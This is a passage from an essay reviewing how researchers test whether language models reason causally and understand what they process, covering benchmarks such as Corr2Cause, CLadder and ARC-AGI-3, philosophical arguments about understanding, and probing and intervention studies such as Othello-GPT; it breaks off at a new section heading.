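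Suppose that A is correlated with B, and B with C, but A and C are independent. If there are no hidden variables, only one graph normally fits: A → B ← C. The statement "A directly causes B" is therefore valid. Now suppose that A and C are correlated, but become independent once B is known. Three graphs fit:

A → B → C
A ← B ← C
A ← B → C

A causes B in only the first of these, so the same statement is invalid.

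Only about 15% of the test statements are valid, so a program that always replied "invalid" would be about 85% accurate. Jin, Liu and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "valid" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of valid statements the model finds). Random guessing scored 20.4 and GPT-4 scored 29.1. The best of the 17 models was BART MNLI, which is much smaller than GPT-4 and scored 33.4.

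The models trained on the benchmark learned much more about its phrasing than about causal inference. One model scored 94.7, but its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the causal statements. Another, a version of GPT-3, fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when they replaced A, B and C with Z, Y and X.

Reasoning models did better without this training. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave o3-mini a prompt that outlined the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs. The method starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes those between independent pairs. It then finds the common effects, such as B in the first example, and directs as many of the remaining lines as it can. o3-mini scored 66.3 with this prompt and 83.8 when each stage was a separate prompt. In an earlier paper, *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language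 Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) found that splitting the algorithm into steps helped five other models, even when the questions were reworded.

For reliability, precision matters more than the combined score. With one prompt, 30% of the statements that o3-mini classified as valid were invalid. With four prompts, that fell to 9%, but o3-mini still missed 22% of the valid statements and used nearly three times as many tokens.

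In these tests the language model did all the reasoning, and software only passed results from one stage to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, o3-mini scored 1.00 for removing lines, 0.99 for finding common effects, 0.95 for directing the other lines and 0.84 for the final verdict. An ordinary solver program can carry out the last two stages without error, so giving it o3-mini's results after the second stage should remove most of the remaining mistakes. This projection applies to questions that list every correlation in a fixed format. To measure the benefit on realistic questions, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without the solver, starting from ordinary text.

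### CLadder: questions with the graph supplied

CLadder, a benchmark that another team led by Zhijing Jin released in 2023, tests all three of Pearl's levels. A program picks a causal graph and some probabilities, computes the right answer, and turns the problem into a short story with a yes-or-no question. The main set has about 10,000 questions. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), the original results were 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing.

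CLadder supplies the causal graph and the numbers, so a high score shows at most that a model can compute with them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't test a model's ability to judge whether the evidence justifies a causal claim. In the kidney-stone case, making that judgment is harder than doing the calculation.

Scores have since risen sharply. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%. The researchers doubt that these scores show causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as the question's length, its first two probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase". The random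 forest answered 86.8% correctly.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who had the treatment | 99.0% | 88.3% |
| Collider bias (two causes of a common effect) | 100% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactuals in a model without chance | 48.6% | 93.4% |
| All types | 86.8% | 93.5% |

The random forest succeeds because CLadder's program leaves patterns in its questions. For many questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities is enough, even when the question gives seven. For collider questions, the answer is always no if the question asks whether one thing affects another, and always yes if it asks whether one thing does *not* affect another.

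Language models could have learned these patterns, because CLadder's questions have been public since 2023. Clarke and colleagues showed how easily this can happen by training four open models on these questions. The models scored 52–64% before training, and all scored above 94% after 16,000 examples.

The researchers also deleted parts of the questions. Without the background and the causal graph, five leading models scored only 0.6 to 4.2 points lower. Removing some or all of the probabilities made the answers impossible to compute, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Smaller changes could have larger effects. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

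Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely exploit superficial patterns, but their evidence is stronger against the benchmark than against the models. A model that can reason causally might still answer correctly without the graph by assuming that there is no confounder, which works for many of CLadder's questions, or by guessing the direction of an effect from the story. Some results in the table also count against their conclusion. If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned the benchmark's shortcuts, it should have done best on the collider questions, where the shortcut is simplest, but it did worst on those. It also got 93% of the counterfactual questions right, while the random forest did no better than guessing on them.

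The researchers' last test used CounterBench. The commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored close to 50%, while the four open models scored between 59.2% and 71.5% after training on 4,000 CLadder questions. The commercial models' prompt required a one-word answer, which may have lowered their scores. In the original CounterBench study, the much older GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt and 75.8% when told to work through the causal steps. A score of 50% can also mean that a model gave the same answer every time, as GPT-4o mini did on four of the five types of question.

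A better benchmark would include many cases like the kidney stone example, where the obvious comparison leads to the wrong conclusion. Its questions and the program that generates them would also stay private, as Clarke and colleagues recommend.

### Are language models causal parrots?

Zečević and colleagues offer a general explanation for why language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly. They start from a theorem about Pearl's levels: observations without causal assumptions can't determine the effects of interventions. A language model learns from text, which is a kind of observation, so it might seem that no amount of text could teach it about causes.

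But text also contains causal statements, so a language model can read on Wikipedia that altitude affects temperature without analysing measurements from many mountains. The researchers propose that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the fact and giving that fact was the best way to predict the text. They call such models "causal parrots". Their proposal would explain why a model can be right about one causal question and wrong about a similar one, and why it repeats false causal claims.

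They present this as a conjecture and say that proving it is probably infeasible, because it would require tracing answers back to the training data. Their experiments on models from 2020–2023 fit the conjecture only partly. GPT-3 correctly answered 9 of 20 questions about chains of causes ("If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?"), and all 20 after it saw worked examples. GPT-4 needed no examples. They suspect that GPT-4 had seen the questions before, and that worked examples let a model copy a pattern of reasoning without understanding it.

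One reply is that the theorem limits what anyone, including a human statistician, can conclude from observations alone. It doesn't stop a system from computing a treatment's effect once the system has a causal graph. Zečević and colleagues accept that text can supply the missing causal assumptions, which is why they call it a loophole. So the theorem can't prove that language models are incapable of causal inference.

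Corr2Cause poses a more direct challenge to the conjecture. Its variables are just letters, so there are no facts about them to recite. o3-mini still reached an F1 score of 83.8 and got the intermediate graphs almost entirely right, so it must have carried out something like the general procedure. That procedure was in the prompt and in the training data, which a defender of the conjecture could raise as an objection, but a student who learns the method from a textbook has also been given the procedure. If following a learned method on new problems counts as parroting, then many people who do causal inference professionally are parroting too.

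Training on causal problems may strengthen this reply. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way also improved on four other benchmarks. However, one of them was CLadder, and Clarke and colleagues object that the study doesn't check whether the model learned to reason or to use shortcuts.

Reciting a well-established causal fact is fine for someone who only wants a correct answer. A model that says smoking causes lung cancer is right, even if it could never have worked that out from patients' records. Recitation fails when nobody has written the answer down, or when the published answer is wrong. If most articles about the kidney-stone treatments quoted only the totals, a causal parrot would recommend treatment B.

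## Behavioural tests of understanding

The argument about causal parrots depends on what would count as understanding, which philosophers debated long before language models existed. Their positions matter for test design because the same score supports different conclusions under different views of understanding.

### What is in dispute

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules and passes back characters that native speakers read as sensible answers, although he doesn't know a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything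 in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

Searle designed the Chinese room to pass every test given from outside. Anyone who accepts his conclusion should therefore not count a model's scores, however high, as evidence that the model understands.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour and looks up each reply. It would converse as well as a person, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Such a machine is impossible to build. If a speaker could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the machine would have to store 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But a machine could pass a test of a few thousand published questions by looking up the answers.

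In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that meaning links words to something outside language, and that a system can't learn this link from text alone. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable that carries messages between two stranded islanders. It learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers in one islander's place. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help. It has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything outside the messages.

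Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This doesn't refute the argument about meaning, because they have read far more than two islanders' messages, including many descriptions of bears. But it does show that failure on practical questions is a poor sign that a system lacks the link between words and the world, since enough text can supply the answers.

Many AI researchers think a system understands something if it has a usable model of it, one that tracks the relevant objects and predicts how they change. This view is easier to test, because a system with such a model should still perform well when the situation changes.

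Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a world model isn't enough for understanding. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone lines up 641 dominoes as the input and pushes the first. One line of dominoes falls if the machine finds a divisor, and another falls if it finds none. The divisor line stays standing because 641 is prime, but a model that tracks every domino can account for each standing domino only by the fact that its neighbour didn't fall.

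Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. According to Karl Popper, someone who can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits doesn't understand Niels Bohr's theory of the atom unless they also know that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

One objection is that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi reply that a framework that can absorb any abstract idea explains less and is harder to prove wrong. I think anyone who raises this objection also concedes most of their point, because the explanation then relies on the concept of a prime number.

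They don't claim that AI models can't understand, and a test can check for some of the abilities they describe. Someone who knows that the domino machine tests whether a number is prime can predict, without simulating the machine, that an input of 643 would bring down the prime line and 645 the divisor line.

### What a test needs

Passing a test is evidence of understanding only if a system that merely imitates would probably have failed. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

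odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | understands) / P(pass | imitates)

Suppose the odds start at even. On a well-known exam, a system that understands might pass with probability 0.95 and an imitator with probability 0.90. A pass then raises the probability of understanding from 50% to only 51%. If new questions cut the imitator's chance to 0.15 and the other system's to 0.90, a pass raises it to 86%. (These numbers are made up, and "imitates" here covers both memorising answers and using shortcuts.)

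A test of understanding needs items that the system can't have memorised, and questions on which understanding and imitation lead to different answers. A simple program that uses only surface features can help estimate how likely an imitator is to succeed. A random forest got 86.8% on CLadder, which showed that an imitator had a high chance of success on that benchmark.

The test designer also needs scores from people who understand the subject. If they get 30% of the items wrong, a model's getting 30% wrong doesn't show that it lacks understanding.

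The designer of a test has to turn retrieval off or control for it, because a system that can search may find a page where someone else has worked out the answer, and repeating that answer wouldn't show that the system understood the question. One control is to write new questions and block pages that discuss them. Another is to compare scores with and without search. Turning search off isn't enough by itself, because the model may have memorised the same page in training.

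### Familiar problems with a change

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed one assumption in each of 11 familiar tasks. In one, models had to add in base nine, where 27 + 62 = 100 (25 + 56 = 81 in base ten). In another, chess games started with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and the other models often did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. The researchers also checked that the models had understood the change, for instance by asking which number comes next in base nine.

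People would also do worse in base nine, at least at first, because they have practised base ten for years, so a drop in performance is compatible with understanding addition. Whether someone can get the right answer with enough time matters more, but the models in this study predate those that reason at length before they answer.

GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released in 2024, turns school maths problems into templates and varies the names and numbers. Models' scores moved noticeably between versions of the same problem. Adding an irrelevant detail had a much larger effect, cutting accuracy by up to 65% across the models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

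Pupils learn that the numbers in a maths problem are usually all needed, so some would probably subtract the kiwis as well. Without scores from people on the same problems, it is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects a failure to understand. Both studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are little evidence about current ones. o3-mini later succeeded on Corr2Cause, where older models had failed when letters changed, which suggests that sensitivity to wording isn't a fixed property of language models.

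### Defining a concept and using it

Exams for people can use a small sample of questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models may misunderstand things in other ways, which would make such exams invalid for them.

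"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" represents an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that no person could answer correctly while holding a wrong interpretation. A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but its f still differs from f* somewhere. For example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write lines that fit it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

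One study tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, but even after defining a concept correctly, they still made many mistakes when using it.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
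| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the actual error rate, because the researchers scaled it so that 1 would correspond to guessing. The newest model tested, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025.

The main weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't have people do the tasks. They only give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a Reddit post, which is one of the tasks. A correct definition may therefore not be enough to show understanding in people either.

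The researchers partly addressed this by adding correct classifications to the keystone. Models that passed the longer test were still unlikely to get all ten further questions right. That standard is strict, though, since someone who is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only about 60% of the time.

The study also tested whether models' answers were consistent. A model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later had to classify it as one or the other. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in about a third of cases and o3-mini's in fewer than 2%, so the rate varied greatly even among models of that period.

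In a more general procedure, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. o3-mini's grade differed from the expected one about a third of the time. Some of the answers were errors the model had been asked to write, so an unexpected grade might only mean that it had failed to write a wrong answer. The paper treats the result as a lower bound on misunderstanding, which seems too strong for those cases.

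### Small changes to a conversation

*PRAGWORLD*, a benchmark published in 2026 by Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, tests whether a model updates its picture of a situation when a conversation changes slightly. One change turns a speaker's statement that Noah didn't leave oranges in the garage into a statement that he did. Others swap two objects, alter a quantity, or replace "all" with "some" or "and" with "or". After each conversation, the model answers a yes-or-no question.

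A model is *robustly accurate* on a conversation if it answers the original and every altered version correctly. On the 500 hand-written items, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 49%, and GPT-3.5 scored 43%. All the models were small or old, so these scores don't indicate how well current chatbots would do.

Vashistha and colleagues conclude that the models' picture of the conversation is brittle, but their more detailed figures make me doubt this. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell only slightly, from 79% on the original questions to 74% on the altered ones. It also got 74% right on alterations that reversed the correct answer. If it had repeated its original answers, it would have got only about 21% of these right.

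The low robust score comes mostly from requiring several correct answers in a row. Each original had about four altered versions, so even a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would be robustly accurate on only about 77% of the conversations. Phi-3.5-mini seems to have followed the changes fairly well while making ordinary mistakes throughout.

Some models were also biased toward one answer. GPT-3.5 got 94% of the questions right when the answer was "no" but only 53% when it was "yes". Some of the benchmark's correct answers depend on how people normally talk. In strict logic, "some grapefruits are in the playroom" is true even if all of them are there, but in the benchmark "some" means "not all".

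### Routes, detours and orbits

Researchers can also test whether a model treats equivalent situations the same way. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this in networks trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes in Manhattan. A network should allow the same next turns after any two routes that reach the same junction with the same destination, and usually different turns after routes that reach different junctions. Together, these checks show whether the network's predictions fit a single map.

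The networks almost always produced legal turns, but their predictions didn't fit the real street map. A map reconstructed from the predictions contained streets that don't exist and that would have had to pass over others. The problem showed up when the networks had to handle detours. For a network trained on the shortest routes, forcing an unexpected turn about 1% of the time cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A network trained on random routes did much better, probably because its training data included cars in places where a sensible driver would not have gone.

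This is good evidence that accurate predictions on ordinary routes don't require an accurate map. The comparison with people is less clear, because their mental maps are also distorted, though most drivers can get round a closed street. The networks were also small and were trained only on routes. A chatbot is also trained on text about streets, and can use a map if it has the tools.

A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It did this very accurately. The researchers then gave it a small amount of extra training on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. Newton's law gives that force as

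F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits should have needed few examples to pick this up. Instead, its predictions followed formulas that made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

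The network had evidently learned to extend orbits without learning anything it could readily reuse as Newton's law. But its original training never required it to represent forces, and Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. Calling this a lack of understanding uses Newton's explanation as the standard. A network could fail that standard and still meet a lower one, such as predicting where a planet will be after an unfamiliar disturbance.

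### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Two earlier benchmarks in the series used puzzles made of coloured squares, which models received as grids of numbers. The foundation kept the official test puzzles private, but models could still train on huge numbers of similar ones. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" while reasoning, which matches the benchmark's colour codes, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the new benchmark, treats this as strong evidence that puzzles of this type were in the training data.

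The new benchmark consists of games on a 64-by-64 grid. A player can press a few keys or click on a square, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures. They rejected a game as too similar to another if a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate programs. They also ran up to a million random moves to check that nobody could get past the later levels by luck.

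The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need, which penalises trial and error. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model receives and retains. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

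| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could see brief notes but lost its private reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with that harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and a summary of the older material.

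Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

The gap between Astra's two scores shows that the benchmark tests a model together with its memory. The Provider Adapter harness preserves what the model has worked out during the game, but doesn't supply outside facts as a search engine would. Human players also keep their memories from one move to the next, so I think the higher score is the fairer comparison with people. The lower score measures how well Astra can play when it has to write down everything it will need, which would matter if another person or program had to take over from its notes.

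Astra scored 96.7% with its memory preserved, even at the lowest reasoning setting, so longer reasoning can't explain most of the gap. Much of the system's information about a game is in its context, and the harness removes some of it by discarding the system's reasoning.

The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by people who completed that level, so it excludes those who gave up. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Every game is solvable by some people, but any one person may not be able to solve them all. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48%, although it had an interest in making the test look hard.

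Astra's notes included compact descriptions of objects, rules and planned moves. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it run code, and it wrote programs to simulate a game and check their predictions against what happened, in effect building its own world-model module.

This is the best behavioural evidence in this section that a language model can form a usable model of something new, but its scope is narrow. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize says the result isn't proof of human-level general intelligence. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on similar games, since 25 are public and developers can generate more. The private games differ from the public ones, but outsiders can't check how closely Astra's training resembled them.

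The result is also weak evidence about whether Astra's factual claims are reliable, because a system can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people and still guess at facts it doesn't know, such as a person's birthday. TNW reports that in Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, Astra gave a wrong answer to 51% of the questions it didn't get right, down from 92% for Sol.

### When competence requires a model

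Tests like these give evidence about particular systems. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching a room and then opening a door, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate how the environment works, with an error of at most

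√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time. The agent chooses between a left button, which succeeds if the door then opens at most k times in ten tries, and a right button, which succeeds if it opens more than k times. When k is 6, the right button is better, with a 65% chance of success. When k is 7, the left button is better, with a 62% chance. The point where a good agent switches therefore shows that the door opens about 70% of the time, even if the agent never states a probability.

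The condition is demanding. Under the bound, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle sequences of 201 steps reveals a transition probability of 50% only to within 5 percentage points. For a transition probability of 1%, the possible error is also about 1 point, so the agent might have learned nothing about this rare event.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, can see the whole state, and acts deterministically. But the proof needs only a small selection of the goals, and in simulations with 20 states, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

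A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Good answers to single questions therefore don't imply a world model under these theorems. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet their conditions either, because Astra pursued one goal in each of many games, while the proof requires many goals in the same environment.

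Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment. For example, a system might predict flu from coughing. A cough becomes weaker evidence of flu if smoke makes everyone cough, and stronger evidence if flu becomes more common. If the system adjusts correctly to many changes of this kind, alone and in combination, we can infer from its predictions that flu causes coughing and not the reverse.

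The theorem applies to almost all decision problems in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when it only makes a prediction, and the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. The agent must also respond well to each change that the researchers specify. If its responses are slightly worse than optimal, the researchers can recover only an approximate causal model, which may miss weak effects. Responding well to every specified change is a much higher standard than answering causal questions in a benchmark, and nobody has shown that a chatbot meets it across open-ended subjects.

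*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. Even if every state looks the same to an agent, it can satisfy the extended theorem by choosing the more likely goal at the start and then moving at random. It may reach the goal without being able to tell that it has.

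An agent like that has information about its world, but few people would say that it understands where it is. Richens and colleagues likewise claim only that their theorem shows the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows what it represents. Finding out whether a network uses such a model requires evidence from inside the network.

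## Tests that intervene inside the model

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes a clear case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and set it four tasks. In all four, they could read the word "Spanish" off the model's activations. They then replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model now answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The pattern held across eight passages.

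The model must have used some information about the language to keep writing Spanish, but not the representation the researchers had read. A probe alone would have given the same result for all four tasks.

The probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. In a study of the board game Othello, a probe trained on a network with random weights got about 26% of the squares wrong, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". The network had learned nothing, but its activations still contained information about the moves it had received.

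### Copying a variable from one run to another

An *interchange intervention* tests what a group of activations represents. Suppose researchers think that a model answers questions about a box by first working out which room it is in, and that certain activations hold the room. They write two stories:

- The study is green and the bedroom is blue. The box is in the study. What colour is the room with the box?
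- The study is white and the bedroom is red. The box is in the bedroom. What colour is the room with the box?

The model answers "green" to the first story and "red" to the second. The researchers save the chosen activations from the second run, then run the first story again with those activations in place of the originals. The rest of the network continues as usual.

| Answer after copying | What the copied activations probably held |
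|---|---|
| Blue | The room (the bedroom, which is blue in the first story) |
| Red | The finished answer to the second story |
| Green | Nothing that changed this answer |

Only "blue" fits the hypothesis. It is strong evidence because the model gives that answer to neither story on its own.

The general framework is *causal abstraction*. The hypothesis is a small structural causal model in which the story determines the room, and the room and the story together determine the colour. Setting the room to "bedroom" in that model gives "blue", and copying the activations should have the same effect in the network. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts.

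The score depends on the choice of pairs. If the box is in the same room in half of them, the hypothesis predicts no change for that half, so copying activations that the model ignores would score 50%. A harder test uses only pairs for which the prediction differs from both original answers.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind tests whether a network trained only on lists of Othello moves also represents the board. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, but the list records only the square where the new disc was placed.

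In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

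A probe with a hidden layer could read the board from the trained network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The researchers then changed the activations step by step until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and checked whether the network now predicted the moves that would be legal on the changed board. They calculated the new activations with the probe, whereas an interchange intervention copies them from another run.

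If the edited board had ten legal moves, the researchers compared these with the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. After the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. On boards that no legal game could reach, the edit cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have led to those boards, so the network was not looking up which moves usually followed them.

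Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, had failed to read the board well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the earlier probes were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network represents them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, and a linear probe can't reverse its labels to match. Labeling the discs "mine" or "yours" raised linear accuracy from 75% to 99.6%.

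This also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler calculations may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use the board in addition to any shortcuts.

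A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argues that the network works out the board using many local rules, each covering a few squares. One rule might be that a disc changes colour if the opponent has just played beside it and already has a disc on the other side. This is compatible with the editing results, which test how the network gets from the board to the moves, not how it works out the board from past moves. Such rules can give the right board in nearly every game and still fail in an unusual one.

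*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models' features could be matched to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and different models learned similar features. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one network, but this accuracy doesn't show whether the models use the features.

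### Changing what the instructions mean

In the Othello experiment, the random network showed how much a probe could achieve without a trained model. That control doesn't rule out that the trained network stores a neat record of its input and the probe learns to interpret it.

Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each example showed five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and a program of six to ten instructions that turned each starting grid into its result, but never the positions in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

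Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the model's activations as the model wrote. The probes were fairly accurate, but the activations might have held only the list of instructions, and the probes might have learned to carry them out. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, every instruction had a new meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward. They recalculated the robot's path under each version and trained new probes to read it from the same activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

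| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

(The scores combine the accuracies for the three properties.)

The probes did best with the original meanings, which suggests that the model represented something about what its programs do. But the table also shows that a probe can learn a lot by itself. The larger network scored 82.3 on the real language and 76.1 on one that the model had never encountered. Without this control, the 82.3 would have looked like much stronger evidence.

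The comparison assumes that the new meanings are no harder to learn than the originals. Swapping left and right fits this assumption best, because it mostly produces a mirror image of the path. It also gives the smallest drop, but a probe that could read the real path and reflect it should show only a small drop.

Jin and Rinard intervened on the language rather than the network. Their experiment helps separate what the model represents from what the probe learns, but it doesn't show that the model uses the robot's position to choose the next instruction. To test that, they would have to edit the model's representation of the position and check whether the program changed to match.

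### How a model tracks what a character believes

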